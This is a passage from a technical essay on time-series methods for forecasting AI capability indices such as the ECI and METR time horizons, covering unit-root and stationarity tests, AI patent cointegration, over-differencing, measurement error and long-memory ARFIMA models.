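| Deviation | 4.4 | −2.3 | −4.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Running total | 4.4 | 2.1 | −2.6 | −1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | 0.0 |

The squared totals sum to 35.1 and the average squared deviation is 7.11. With no lags, the statistic is 35.1/(49 × 7.11) = 0.101, below the critical value of 0.146, so the test does not reject stationarity.

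These critical values are not reliable for such a short series. MacKinnon's shortest simulated series had 20 changes, so the value for six is an extrapolation. The KPSS value comes from theory for very long series. A careful analyst would simulate many random walks of seven values, run the same regression on each and find the 5% point of the resulting test statistics.

In a series this short, the γ estimate of −1.055 is not evidence for the trend line. Taken at face value, it means that a deviation vanishes completely by the next half-year. But the average estimate for a random walk with T changes is roughly −7.5/(T + 2), which is −0.94 for six changes. For a fixed line with independent shocks, a similar approximation gives −1.33. The estimate for the ECI lies between the two, somewhat nearer to the random walk. Even if both averages are exact, they differ by only 0.4, and the standard error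 is 0.32.

KPSS also has little room to reject stationarity. With seven values and no lags, its statistic cannot exceed 0.19, so it can never reach the 1% critical value of 0.216. To reject at the 5% level, it would have to reach more than three-quarters of its maximum.

The results also depend on the number of lags. Adding one lag to the Dickey-Fuller regression changes the statistic from −3.3 to −10.8, far beyond the −5.0 that MacKinnon's formula gives for five changes. But the regression then fits four coefficients to five changes, which leaves a single degree of freedom, and almost any data will seem to fit closely. The formula makes no allowance for this, so the apparent rejection is worthless. Using two lags in KPSS raises that statistic from 0.10 to 0.19, which is above its critical value. An analyst who took the standard thresholds at face value could therefore report any of the four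 outcomes:

| | KPSS, no lags (0.10) | KPSS, two lags (0.19) |
|---|---|---|
| **Dickey-Fuller, no lags (−3.3)** | Neither null rejected | Unit root |
| **ADF, one lag (−10.8)** | Trend-stationary | Both nulls rejected |

Running both tests without lags is the most defensible choice, because seven scores are too few to also estimate autocorrelation. Neither test then rejects its null hypothesis, so the results give a forecaster no reason to prefer either of the two intervals for mid-2028.

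### How often the tests detect a return to trend

The *power* of a test is the probability that it rejects its null hypothesis when that hypothesis is false. For a unit-root test, power depends on the length of the series and how quickly deviations fade.

Large-sample theory provides a rough guide. Elliott, Rothenberg and Stock took the number 13.5 for DF-GLS from the point at which even the best possible test with a trend has a power of only 50%, which is where T(1 − φ) = 13.5. For three lengths of series, that condition gives:

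| Observations | Carry-over φ at which power is 50% | Time for a deviation to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.46 | 0.9 periods |
| 50 | 0.73 | 2.2 periods |
| 100 | 0.87 | 4.8 periods |

If deviations fade more slowly than this, the test will miss the return to trend more often than it detects it. In each row, the time for a deviation to halve is about a twentieth of the length of the series or a little less. For the three-year ECI history, that is about eight weeks. The theory is not accurate for so short a series, but it gives a rough idea of how fast a return to trend would have to be for the test to detect it more often than not.

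Cornwall, Chen and Sauley (2021), in *Roots from Trees*, simulated 500,000 series, half with a unit root and half with φ between 0.9 and 0.9999, and compared the common tests on 75,000 of them. ADF correctly identified 55% of the stationary series and wrongly rejected a unit root in 2% of the unit-root series. Phillips-Perron identified 51% of the stationary series, and DF-GLS did no better than ADF. KPSS identified only 25% and misclassified the rest as having unit roots.

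These figures show that the joint result "ADF does not reject, KPSS rejects" is common when deviations fade slowly, which weakens the case for reading it as proof of permanent shocks. They do not measure how well an analyst would do with the right version of each test, because they pool series of different kinds and because Cornwall and colleagues ran every test in its simplest form, although two-thirds of the series had a constant or a trend.

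Cornwall and colleagues also trained a machine-learning classifier to combine the test results with other features of each series. At a 5% threshold for false rejections, it identified 90% of the stationary series, a large improvement. However, they trained and tested it on series generated in the same way, and real data may behave differently. They then applied it to a benchmark set of 14 long-run American economic series, which economists have re-tested since 1982 without settling which are stationary. The original study had judged only one of them, the unemployment rate, to be stationary. The classifier found 2 stationary series at a 1% threshold and 11 at a 10% threshold.

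### Why more frequent data adds little

Recording the best ECI score every month would turn six changes into 36. In *Testing the Random Walk Hypothesis*, Perron and Shiller (1984) calculated how the power of several tests changes with sampling frequency when the number of years is fixed. They tested a random walk against a stationary series in which a constant fraction of each deviation carries over to the next observation. In a wide range of cases, the t-test's power depended more on the number of years than on the number of observations. A *runs test*, which counts unbroken sequences of rises or falls, lost power rapidly once sampling became frequent enough.

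The reason is that a deviation has less time to fade between observations. Suppose that half of each ECI deviation carries over from one half-year to the next. From one month to the next, the share is 0.5^(1/6), or 89%. In the theory above, power depends on T(1 − φ), which changes as follows:

- six half-yearly changes: 6 × 0.5 = 3.0
- 36 monthly changes: 36 × 0.109 = 3.9
- continuous measurement over the same three years: 4.2

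All three are far below the 13.5 needed for 50% power. Monthly scores would help a little, but measuring even more often would add almost nothing. At this rate of fading, reaching 13.5 would take about ten years of scores, which the ECI won't have until around 2033. The calculation also overstates the value of monthly data, because the best score often stays the same for months and then jumps when a developer releases a new model.

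Frequent data is still useful for other purposes, such as estimating the size of short-term fluctuations. But testing for persistence requires deviations that have had time to fade, and only a longer history provides more of them.

### Close rivals that no test can separate

Blough (1992), in *The Relationship between Power and Level for Generic Unit Root Tests*, showed that even with a long series, if a test is valid for unit-root series in general, its power against any stationary series cannot exceed its rate of false rejections. If the test wrongly rejects a unit root at most 5% of the time, it also correctly rejects one at most 5% of the time, which is no better than rejecting at random.

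This is true even though tests like ADF have power in simulations, because every stationary series can be closely matched by series with a unit root. For example, one index might follow a fixed line with independent shocks of about 3 points, and a second might be the same except for an added permanent shock of about 0.01 points each half-year. The second index has a unit root because the small shocks never fade, but after six half-years they have moved it by only about 0.02 points, so no test can distinguish the two. A test that usually rejects a unit root for the first index must also usually reject it, wrongly, for the second. A test that almost never makes that mistake must therefore almost never reject a unit root for the first index either.

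The economist John Cochrane made the same argument in 1991. It also works in the other direction. If 99.9% of each deviation carries over to the next half-year, the series is stationary, but 99.4% of a shock remains after six half-years.

Practical tests gain power by ruling out such nearly indistinguishable processes. ADF with two lags, for example, assumes that two past changes are enough to describe the autocorrelation. This may be sensible, but the analyst assumes it rather than inferring it from the data. Farmer and Lafond cited Blough's result when they set unit-root tests aside.

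This limit is tolerable for forecasting because nearly identical processes also give nearly the same forecasts over moderate horizons. In a forecast for mid-2028, four half-years ahead, permanent shocks of 0.01 points would add almost nothing to the error, so it hardly matters whether the index strictly has a unit root, whereas permanent shocks of 3 points would add a great deal. The useful quantity is the size of the permanent part of each shock, which a yes-or-no test does not estimate. Campbell and Perron likewise recommended unit-root tests as practical devices for choosing reasonable restrictions and approximations, not as a way to uncover a "true relation".

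### AI and robot patents

The closest published application of these tests to AI progress uses patent data, and its series are much longer than the ECI. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (Giovanni Guidetti, Riccardo Leoncini and Mariele Macaluso) covers 39 years, from 1980 to 2018. It leaves out 2019 because patent offices had not yet published all of that year's applications.

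They count patent families, which are groups of applications that protect the same invention in different countries. They sorted these into 257,680 families for core AI, 50,733 for traditional robots and 7,626 for AI-enhanced robots. A robot patent counts as AI-enhanced if its title or abstract contains a term from a list of AI keywords, such as "machine learning". They also divided the data by technical class.

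One study of patenting ran ADF and KPSS tests on the logarithm of patenting in each class. It concluded that every class it could test was I(1), meaning non-stationary until differenced once, and then modeled the yearly changes.

| Class | Model of the yearly changes |
|---|---|
| Human necessities | 2 past changes, 3 past shocks |
| Operations and transport | 2 past changes, 2 past shocks |
| Mechanical engineering | Independent shocks |
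| Physics | Independent shocks |
| Electricity | Independent shocks |
| New technologies | 2 past changes, 2 past shocks |

The construction series was too short to test. In the three classes with independent shocks, the logarithm of patenting follows a random walk, so an unusually high number of physics patents in one year would raise the forecast for every later year by the same percentage. This agrees with the evidence from technology costs.

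The evidence is hard to weigh because Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso published the chosen models but not the ADF and KPSS statistics. Without those statistics, readers cannot tell whether the test results were clear or marginal, and they also cannot tell whether the ADF regressions included a trend. The three researchers describe yearly counts, shares of all patenting and accumulated stocks, but do not specify which of these they tested. The choice matters because an accumulated stock is a running total, so it keeps every past shock by construction.

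With 39 yearly values, a unit-root test can distinguish a random walk from deviations that fade quickly, but not from ones that fade slowly. By the 13.5 rule, the test's power falls below 50% if more than about 65% of a deviation carries over from one year to the next, a half-life of about 1.6 years. A patent boom that took five years to fade could easily look permanent. The KPSS results do not remove this doubt, because KPSS also tends to mistake slow fading for a unit root, and a break in the trend can mislead both tests.

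**Cointegration.** Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso then tested whether AI and robot patenting move together. Two I(1) series are *cointegrated* if some combination of them is stationary. Each series can wander anywhere, but the gap between them keeps returning to its usual size. The standard procedure regresses one series on the other and applies a Dickey-Fuller test to the residuals. The null hypothesis is that the series are not cointegrated.

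They tested three pairs of series in each of five regions, grouping patent applications first by the office that received them and then by the applicant's country. The table lists the pairs they reported as cointegrated at the 5% level or better, with the test statistics.

| Region | By patent office | By applicant's country |
|---|---|---|
| China | AI and AI-enhanced robots (−5.07); AI-enhanced and traditional robots (−3.50) | AI and AI-enhanced robots (−4.71); AI-enhanced and traditional robots (−8.20) |
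| United States | AI-enhanced and traditional robots (−3.37) | None |
| Europe | AI and traditional robots (−4.54); AI-enhanced and traditional robots (−4.34) | None |
| Japan | AI and AI-enhanced robots (−3.60) | None |
| South Korea | None | AI and traditional robots (−3.57) |

They interpreted the pattern as a difference between national systems of innovation. In their account, the Chinese state coordinates companies and universities, so AI research and robotics advance together, whereas American companies compete in a market with less coordination.

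Some of these results are weaker than they look. The test needs stricter critical values than a test on a single series because the regression has already minimized the residuals being tested. For two series and 38 changes, MacKinnon's formula gives −3.50 at the 5% level and −4.20 at 1%. The American pair does not reach the 5% value. The Chinese pair, at −3.50, only just reaches it, although the paper marks the result as significant at the 1% level. The results for AI and AI-enhanced robots in China pass easily under either standard.

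The statistic also depends on which series the analyst uses as the dependent variable, and MacKinnon suggests running the regression both ways when a result is borderline. Some yearly counts outside the United States are zero. The regressions include extra variables to allow for this, which makes the standard critical values even less accurate.

Another set of tests divides the data by both region and technical class, giving 83 results. The paper marks 28 of them as significant at the 5% level or better, but only 18 pass MacKinnon's critical value of −3.50. If no pair were cointegrated, about four would pass by chance. So some of these relationships are probably real, but a list of individual classes is likely to include a few false positives.

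The negative results deserve more caution than the positive ones. The tests found no cointegration among American applicants, which could mean that AI and robot patenting are unconnected there, or that the gap between them closes too slowly to detect in 39 yearly values. Because the null hypothesis is that no link exists, a weak test would fail to reject it in either case. The problem is worse for AI-enhanced robots. Very few such patents existed before 2010, so the informative part of the record is closer to ten years than to 39.

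## Differencing too much and too little

An analyst who cannot tell whether the ECI follows a fixed line or a random walk still has to choose between modeling the scores and modeling their changes. Modeling the changes when the scores follow a fixed line is called *over-differencing*, and it makes forecasts noisier and their intervals too wide. The opposite mistake, fitting a line to a random walk, produces false cycles and far too much confidence in the slope.

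### Taking changes of a steady trend

If the index follows a line with slope b and independent shocks u_t, each change is

Δy_t = b + u_t − u_(t−1)

Each shock now appears twice, with opposite signs. If an index should gain 6 points every half-year but reads 3 points too high once, it will show a gain of 9 points and then a gain of 3.

If σ² is the variance of one shock, the changes have variance 2σ², twice that of the deviations from the line. Neighbouring changes share a shock, which raises one and lowers the other. Their covariance is therefore −σ², and their autocorrelation at lag one is −σ²/(2σ²) = −0.5. The autocorrelation is zero at longer lags.

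These changes are a *moving average*, a weighted sum of the current shock and past ones. In the form v_t + θv_(t−1), which Farmer and Lafond used for technology costs, over-differencing means θ = −1, which statisticians call a *moving-average unit root*. When θ is strictly between −1 and 1, a forecaster can work out the latest shock from recent changes, because the weight on a change k periods back is (−θ)^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. At θ = −1 every weight is 1, so old changes matter as much as new ones.

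A forecaster who knows the slope and uses the last k changes has a one-step error variance of σ²(1 + 1/(k + 1)). That is 2σ² with no past changes, 1.5σ² with one and 1.33σ² with two, compared with σ² for someone who knows the line. Over-differencing therefore does little harm if the forecaster goes on to model the autocorrelation it creates. The random walk with drift ignores that autocorrelation. Its forecast uses only the first and last readings, and for h steps ahead, after n changes, it equals

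(1 + h/n)y_T − (h/n)y_1

If the index really follows a line, both readings contain temporary noise. For the ECI in mid-2028, where h = 4 and n = 6, the forecast error variance is then

σ²[1 + (1 + h/n)² + (h/n)²] = 4.2σ²

compared with 2.9σ² for the fitted line. The noise in the last score, which the forecaster carries into every future value, does most of the damage.

The waste grows with the length of the history. The variance of the drift estimated from the end points is 1.6 times that of the least-squares slope with seven readings, and 7 times with forty.

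### Fitting a line to a random walk

Fitting a line to a random walk by least squares leaves residuals that seem to follow a cycle. Nelson and Kang (1981), in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series*, calculated the average autocorrelations of these residuals. The cycle's typical length is 0.83 times the length of the sample, so a longer record lengthens the cycle without removing it. Autocorrelation in the walk's changes makes little difference to the cycle.

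For seven half-yearly scores, the false cycle would last almost three years. The ECI's deviations from its trend line start at +4.4, fall to −4.7 in June 2024 and end at +1.2. A random walk would often produce the same shape, though an analyst could describe it as a slump followed by a recovery and look for causes.

Fitting a line can also suggest a trend where none exists. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the Use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, regressed random walks with no drift on time. The line appeared to explain about 44% of the variation, regardless of the series' length. Conventional tests were strongly biased towards finding a trend, and the Cochrane-Orcutt method, a standard correction for autocorrelated errors, only partly removed the bias. Pairs of unrelated random walks also appeared correlated after detrending. Removing trend lines from the ECI and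 training compute and then correlating the residuals therefore risks finding a spurious correlation.

The false confidence comes from the formula for the slope's standard error, which assumes the residuals are independent. In a random walk, neighbouring residuals contain mostly the same shocks. For a long random walk of T observations, the reported standard error is too small by a factor of about √(1.5T). The factor is about 12 for 100 observations, which agrees with Clements and Hendry's simulations. For seven observations, the exact factor is 2.9.

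The least-squares slope of the ECI is 6.6 points per half-year, with a reported standard error of 0.6. If the index is a random walk, the best estimate of its drift is 6.1 points per half-year, with a standard error of 1.7. The index is clearly rising in either case, but its pace is much less certain than the least-squares standard error implies.

### A measured example: income in 381 cities

An analyst cannot tell from seven scores which of these errors they are making, but can tell from a large set of long records. *Detectability limits of scaling laws* (Kirkley, September 2026) examined how personal income rises with population in 381 American metropolitan areas from 1969 to 2019. In such a scaling law, an exponent of 1 means income grows in proportion to population, and a higher one means it grows faster. Theories of urban growth predict exponents that differ by only 0.05 to 0.1.

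Kirkley fitted the relationship within each city after removing national trends. Each city's deviations from the fitted relationship lasted for decades and behaved almost like a random walk, with yearly steps whose autocorrelation averaged only 0.11. Kirkley compared the observed standard error of the exponent with two formulas, one assuming that the deviations follow a random walk and one assuming that they are *white noise*, meaning independent of each other. The observed standard error treats each city's whole record as one unit, so it allows for any persistence within a city.

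| Years of data | Observed | Random-walk formula | White-noise formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.071 | 0.076 | 0.119 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.062 | 0.046 |
| 20 | 0.052 | 0.041 | 0.016 |
| 35 | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.006 |
| 51 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.003 |

Over the full 51 years, the white-noise formula understated the uncertainty by a factor of 6.4. It was about right for a ten-year record, so a check on a short record would not have revealed the error. The random-walk formula was within 10% of the observed figure for records of 35 years or more.

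The choice of standard error changes the conclusion. The estimated exponent within cities, 1.013, would be about four standard errors above 1 if the white-noise standard error were used, which would look like strong evidence that income grows faster than population. It is less than one observed standard error above 1, and Kirkley concluded that the data are consistent with income being proportional to population.

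Using yearly changes would also have given a more precise estimate. When deviations follow a random walk, the most precise method uses yearly changes and weights each city according to its volatility. Its theoretical standard error over 51 years is 0.010, about half that of the fit to levels.

The result shows how badly the usual formula can fail on real data when deviations persist, and that the failure grows with the length of the record. It does not show that AI capability behaves like city income. Kirkley regressed income on population, not on time, and had 381 series to average over, whereas there is only one best ECI score at any date.

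### Detecting over-differencing

The simplest check is the lag-one autocorrelation of the changes. A value near −0.5 suggests the original series was already stationary around its trend, and a value near 0 suggests a random walk.

The autocorrelation of the ECI's six changes is −0.07, with a standard error of about 0.4. The range within two standard errors, −0.88 to 0.75, includes both −0.5, the value for a fixed line, and 0.45, the value implied by Farmer and Lafond's correction for technology costs. Estimates from so few changes are also biased, averaging −0.17 for a random walk and roughly −0.43 for a fixed line. The ECI's figure is closer to the random walk's average, but chance could easily produce it in either case.

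A second check compares the variance of the changes with the variance of the deviations from the line. Over-differencing should make the first about double the second. Fitting a line to seven values of a random walk also raises the ratio, because it shrinks the deviations. After allowing for the small sample, the expected ratio is about 1.7 for a random walk and 2.3 for a fixed line. The ECI's ratio is 1.8, which, like its autocorrelation, is closer to the value for a random walk but doesn't rule out a fixed line.

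**Moving-average unit-root tests** directly test the null hypothesis that θ = −1. *Pile-up probabilities for the Laplace likelihood estimator of a non-invertible first order* (2006) explains that testing for this root in the changes is equivalent to testing whether a trend line plus independent noise adequately models the original series. A likelihood-ratio test compares the model's fit to the data at θ = −1 with its fit at the best value of θ. *Unit roots in moving averages beyond first order* (2012) extends the theory to moving averages with more than one past shock. Its likelihood-ratio test is competitive with an earlier test by Katsuto Tanaka when θ is very close to −1, and more powerful otherwise.

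Estimates of θ tend to pile up at −1, so an estimate of −1 doesn't establish that the true value is −1. Shephard (1993) reviewed the evidence in *Distribution of the ML Estimator of an MA(1) and a Local Level*. When the true value is −1, the maximum-likelihood estimate in a long series is exactly −1 about 66% of the time. But when Craig Ansley and Paul Newbold simulated 10,000 series of 50 observations with a true value of −0.9, about a third of the estimates fell between −0.99 and −1. Those estimates imply that 1% or less of each surprise was permanent, when the true share was 10%.

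Some estimation methods assume there is no moving-average unit root (θ = −1). *Parametric generalized spectrum for heavy-tailed time series* (2026) cites two recent examples and proposes a test for series with extreme shocks. An analyst who differences a series as a precaution and then applies either of the two estimation methods may violate the method's main assumption.

**The Leybourne-McCabe test** takes stationarity as its null hypothesis, as KPSS does, but handles short-lived autocorrelation by first fitting a model to the changes instead of adjusting the variance in the denominator. The model includes past changes and a moving-average term, which absorbs the effect of over-differencing that would otherwise distort the other coefficients. The analyst then filters the original series with those coefficients and calculates a KPSS-like statistic on the result. *A Consistent Test for a Unit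 Root* (Leybourne and McCabe, 1994) applied the test to several American economic series and reported findings that contrasted sharply with those of standard unit-root tests.

The ECI series is too short to benefit from this test. With no past changes in the model, there is nothing to filter, and the basic form of the test reduces to KPSS without lags, which did not reject stationarity. The Python library statsmodels can choose the number of lags automatically, up to half the length of the series. For the seven ECI scores, that would allow three lags, far too many to estimate from six changes.

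### A random walk observed with noise

The fixed line and the random walk both leave out something plausible. True capability could follow a random walk, because a new training method stays available once a company has discovered it, while the published score also contains temporary measurement error. The *noisy-level model* includes both:

L_t = L_(t−1) + μ + η_t

y_t = L_t + ε_t

Here L_t is the true level, η_t is a permanent shock to it and ε_t is the measurement error in the published score y_t. The changes in the score are

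Δy_t = μ + η_t + ε_t − ε_(t−1)

Let q be the variance of the permanent shocks divided by the variance of the noise. The lag-one autocorrelation of the changes is then −1/(q + 2), and it is zero at longer lags. A moving average with one past shock has the same pattern, with an autocorrelation of θ/(1 + θ²) at lag one. Setting the two equal gives the formula that Shephard uses:

q = −(1 + θ)²/θ

The noisy-level model is therefore equivalent to an *IMA(1,1)* model, an integrated moving average in which differencing once leaves a moving average with one past shock. At q = 0, the true level follows a fixed line and θ = −1. As q grows, θ approaches 0 and the model approaches a random walk.

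To forecast, the analyst compares each new score with its forecast and adds a fraction w = 1 + θ of the surprise to the estimated level. Forecasters used this method, called *exponential smoothing*, as a rule of thumb before the economist John Muth showed that it is the right one for this model. If GPT-5.5 Pro scored 1.6 points above its forecast, the forecast for every later date changes as follows.

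| q | Autocorrelation of changes | θ | Share carried forward | Rise in forecast (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −1.00 | 0% | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | −0.48 | −0.73 | 27% | 0.4 |
| 1 | −0.33 | −0.38 | 62% | 1.0 |
| 10 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 92% | 1.5 |
| No noise | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 1.6 |

At q = 0.1, the autocorrelation is almost the same as for a fixed line, but the forecaster should add about a quarter of each forecast error to later forecasts rather than none.

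Information about measurement error can help where the series is too short. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro implies a standard error of about 1.8 points. If every half-yearly score had an independent error of that size, noise would account for 6.5 of the 17.7 units of variance in the changes. Then q would be about 3.4 and w would be 0.81, so the forecast should rise by about 1.3 points. The expected autocorrelation of the changes would be −0.18, which is compatible with the −0.07 in the data.

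The model also gives an intermediate forecast interval. When the drift is known, the forecast variance h steps ahead is V[1 + (h − 1)w²], where V is the variance of a one-step surprise. For the ECI in mid-2028, the standard error is 7.1 points, compared with 8.4 for a pure random walk on the same basis. These are original calculations, and they probably overstate the independent noise, since Epoch scores different models partly on the same benchmarks.

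Measurement error can only push the autocorrelation of the changes below zero, so the noisy-level model cannot reproduce the positive values that Farmer and Lafond found in most of their cost series. The same problem appears in Kirkley's data. Kirkley fitted a random walk plus noise to the growth of the city deviations over periods of 1 to 20 years, and the fitted variances imply a q of about 2.6. With that q, the autocorrelation of yearly steps should be −0.22, but the measured average is +0.11.

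### Measurement error in METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons have much larger measurement errors than the ECI, relative to the steps between models. METR's January 2026 table gives GPT-5 a 50% time horizon of 214 minutes, with a 95% interval from 117 to 480 (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released about three and a half months after GPT-5, has a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

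The step from 214 to 320 minutes is log₂(320/214) = 0.58 doublings. On the same scale, the intervals imply standard errors of about 0.52 doublings for GPT-5 and 0.54 for Opus 4.5. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the step would be

√(0.52² + 0.54²) = 0.75 doublings

which is larger than the step itself. The shock relative to the trend is smaller still. At the doubling time of 131 days that METR estimated for models since 2023, three and a half months should bring about 0.8 doublings. Opus 4.5 therefore fell short of the trend by about a quarter of a doubling, only a third of the standard error.

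But the errors are correlated, because METR tests the models on the same tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) explained in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that tasks that take a person the same time can differ widely in difficulty for a model. If METR's tasks happen to be unusually easy for models, every model's horizon comes out too long. This error largely cancels in the difference between two models' horizons, so Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single horizon.

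The size of the reduction depends on the correlation between the two errors, as these original calculations show.

| Correlation between the errors | Standard error of the step (doublings) | Step divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 2.5 |

The correlation would have to be about 0.85 for the step to reach two standard errors. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.73 between different models' success on individual tasks, not between the errors in their horizons. In a note on the limits of its method, METR described the error bars for comparing two models as only "a bit smaller" than those for single models.

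An analyst cannot calculate the missing correlation from METR's published intervals, because METR runs a separate *bootstrap* for each model. Each bootstrap recalculates the model's horizon many times on random resamples of the task families, tasks and attempts. The analyst could instead draw one resample of tasks, recalculate both models' horizons on it, record the difference and repeat with new resamples. The standard deviation of those differences would estimate the standard error of the step.

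Testing models on the same tasks does not remove errors that affect one model more than another. About 15% of the tasks are public. When METR excluded them in March 2026, most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7. This fall of about 0.7 doublings came mainly from a few machine-learning research tasks on which the model did very well.

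Repeating the tests also gives different results. METR ran five models on the same set of tasks using two software systems. A model's two horizons typically differed by 0.36 doublings, although part of the difference was systematic, because two models did significantly better on the older system. A repeat with three models on the larger task set produced much smaller differences.

Only errors specific to one measurement behave like ε_t in the noisy-level model. An error that raises every log horizon by the same amount cancels out when the series is differenced, but one that grows with capability looks like faster progress. METR's choice of statistical method caused an error of the second kind, and correcting it in March 2026 cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% while affecting earlier ones less. METR suspects a similar error in the estimated lengths of the longest tasks. It estimated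 that this could overstate the leading models' horizons by around 30%, but could not rule out anything from zero to 60%. Neither a random walk nor a noisy-level model can separate such an error from real progress, because both include it in the drift.

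## Long memory: shocks that fade slowly

The noisy-level model splits each surprise into a part that never fades and a part that is gone by the next reading. A shock could also fade gradually over many years, which happens when the memory parameter d lies between 0 and 1. If the ECI had d = 0.8, 64% of a shock would remain after two years and 47% after ten. Even so, a standard unit-root test would probably fail to distinguish the index from a random walk.

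### Differencing a fractional number of times

Let L be the *lag operator*, which replaces a value with the one before it, so that Lx_t = x_(t−1). An ordinary change is then (1 − L)x_t, and a change of changes is (1 − L)²x_t. Granger and Joyeux (1980), in *An Introduction to Long-Memory Time Series Models and Fractional Differencing*, and Hosking (1981), in *Fractional Differencing*, allowed the exponent to be a fraction. The binomial theorem gives

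(1 − L)^d = 1 − dL − [d(1 − d)/2]L² − [d(1 − d)(2 − d)/6]L³ − …

Each weight equals the previous one multiplied by (k − 1 − d)/k, where k is the number of periods back. For d = 0.4, the first five weights are 1, −0.4, −0.12, −0.064 and −0.0416, so the fractional difference is

x_t − 0.4x_(t−1) − 0.12x_(t−2) − 0.064x_(t−3) − 0.0416x_(t−4) − …

At d = 1, every weight after the second is zero, but at d = 0.4 the weights shrink slowly and never reach zero. For the seventh ECI score, about a third of the weight on past values therefore belongs to half-years before the first score.

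For a series with a trend, the model applies to the deviations x_t from the trend line:

y_t = a + bt + x_t, where (1 − L)^d x_t = e_t

and the shocks e_t are independent.

### How much of a shock remains

Inverting the fractional difference expresses each deviation as a weighted sum of past shocks:

x_t = e_t + ψ_1e_(t−1) + ψ_2e_(t−2) + …

The *impulse weight* ψ_j is the share of a shock that remains after j periods. Starting from ψ_0 = 1, each weight equals the previous one multiplied by (j − 1 + d)/j. For d = 0.4, the next four weights are 0.4, 0.28, 0.224 and 0.1904. In their survey *Fractional integration and cointegration*, Hualde and Nielsen (2022) show that ψ_j is approximately j^(d−1)/Γ(d) for large j, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The table compares these weights with those of a *first-order autoregression*, in which a constant share of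 each deviation, here half, carries over to the next period.

| Half-years since the shock | Half carries over | d = 0.4 | d = 0.8 | d = 1 | d = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 80% | 100% | 120% |
| 2 | 25% | 28% | 72% | 100% | 132% |
| 4 | 6% | 19% | 64% | 100% | 148% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 54% | 100% | 175% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 7% | 47% | 100% | 199% |

The first two columns are similar for a year and then diverge. At d = 0.8, half of a shock fades in about seven years, but another quarter of it takes more than 200 years to fade. Such a series returns to its trend, but far too slowly to matter much to a forecaster.

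The value of d determines both whether shocks die out and whether the deviations have a finite variance.

| d | Variance of the deviations | Effect of a shock |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Finite | The series swings to the other side of its trend, then the effect dies out |
| 0 | Finite | Dies out at once, or quickly if there is short-run dependence |
| Above 0 but below 0.5 | Finite | Dies out slowly |
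| From 0.5 to just below 1 | Grows without limit | Dies out, but more slowly still |
| Exactly 1 | Grows in proportion to time | Permanent |
| Above 1 | Grows faster than time | Gets larger |

When the differencing parameter d is between 0.5 and 1, every shock eventually fades, but so slowly that the variance of the series keeps growing as new shocks arrive. Dolado, Gonzalo and Mayoral (2005), in *Testing I(1) Against I(d) Alternatives in the Presence of Deterministic Components*, call such series mean-reverting but nonstationary. So even when a KPSS test correctly rejects stationarity, the shocks may still fade.

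Taking the changes of a series lowers its d by 1. The changes of a fixed line with independent shocks have d = −1, and those of a series with d = 0.8 have d = −0.2. A fractional series with d below 0.5 has a lag-one autocorrelation of d/(1 − d), which is −0.5 for the changes of the line and −0.17 for those of the series with d = 0.8. A mildly negative autocorrelation in the changes can therefore indicate long memory as well as measurement error. The ECI's estimated autocorrelation of −0.07 is so imprecise that it is compatible with any d from 0 to well above 1.

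### Long memory and short memory compared

Hydrologists first observed long memory, and the fractional models of the 1980s brought it into economics. In *Persistence in Complex Systems*, Salcedo-Sanz, Casillas-Pérez and colleagues (2022) distinguish short-term persistence, in which values correlate with those close to them in time, from long-term persistence, in which almost all values correlate with one another.

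At d = 0.4, neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.67. A first-order autoregression matches that figure if two-thirds of each deviation carries over to the next period, but it cannot match the correlations at longer lags.

| Lag | Fractional series, d = 0.4 | Autoregression with the same lag-one value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
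| 20 | 0.37 | 0.0003 |

The autoregression's correlations shrink by a constant factor at each lag, so their sum is finite. The fractional series' correlations shrink in proportion to k^(2d−1), where k is the lag, and their sum is infinite when d is above 0. The difference is clearest at lags of ten or more, but the seven ECI scores are at most six half-years apart.

Long memory also makes averages less reliable. For a stationary series of T observations, the standard error of the average shrinks in proportion to T^(d−1/2). Halving it takes four times as much data at d = 0, but about 1,000 times as much at d = 0.4. An analyst may therefore be very unsure of the trend line's level, even with a long record. Long memory affects the slope much less. Halving the slope's standard error takes a record 1.9 times as long at d = 0.4, compared with 1.6 times as long at d = 0.

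### Adding short-run dependence: ARFIMA

A single parameter cannot describe both the first few periods after a shock and the decades that follow. The *autoregressive fractionally integrated moving-average (ARFIMA)* model therefore adds short-run terms:

(1 − φ_1L − … − φ_pL^p)(1 − L)^d x_t = (1 + θ_1L + … + θ_qL^q)e_t

The ARFIMA(p, d, q) model has p autoregressive terms and q moving-average terms, which control short-run behavior, while d controls how quickly the effects of old shocks fade. The IMA(1,1) model behind exponential smoothing is ARFIMA(0, 1, 1), and the simple fractional model above is ARFIMA(0, d, 0).

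Farmer and Lafond's θ of 0.63 implies a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.45 between yearly changes in technology costs. A fractional series with d of about 1.3 would produce the same autocorrelation. Under Farmer and Lafond's model, a shock's effect on cost stops growing after one year, whereas at d = 1.3 it grows indefinitely. An ARFIMA model can include both effects, so fitting one can show which explains the data better, provided that the record is long enough to show what happens after the first year.

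In short records, it is hard to tell autoregression from long memory. Hualde and Nielsen point out that an autoregression with φ_1 = 1 and d = 0 is the same model as d = 1 with no autoregressive term. When φ_1 is close to 1, the common estimators therefore tend to indicate long memory where none exists.

### Effects on the forecast

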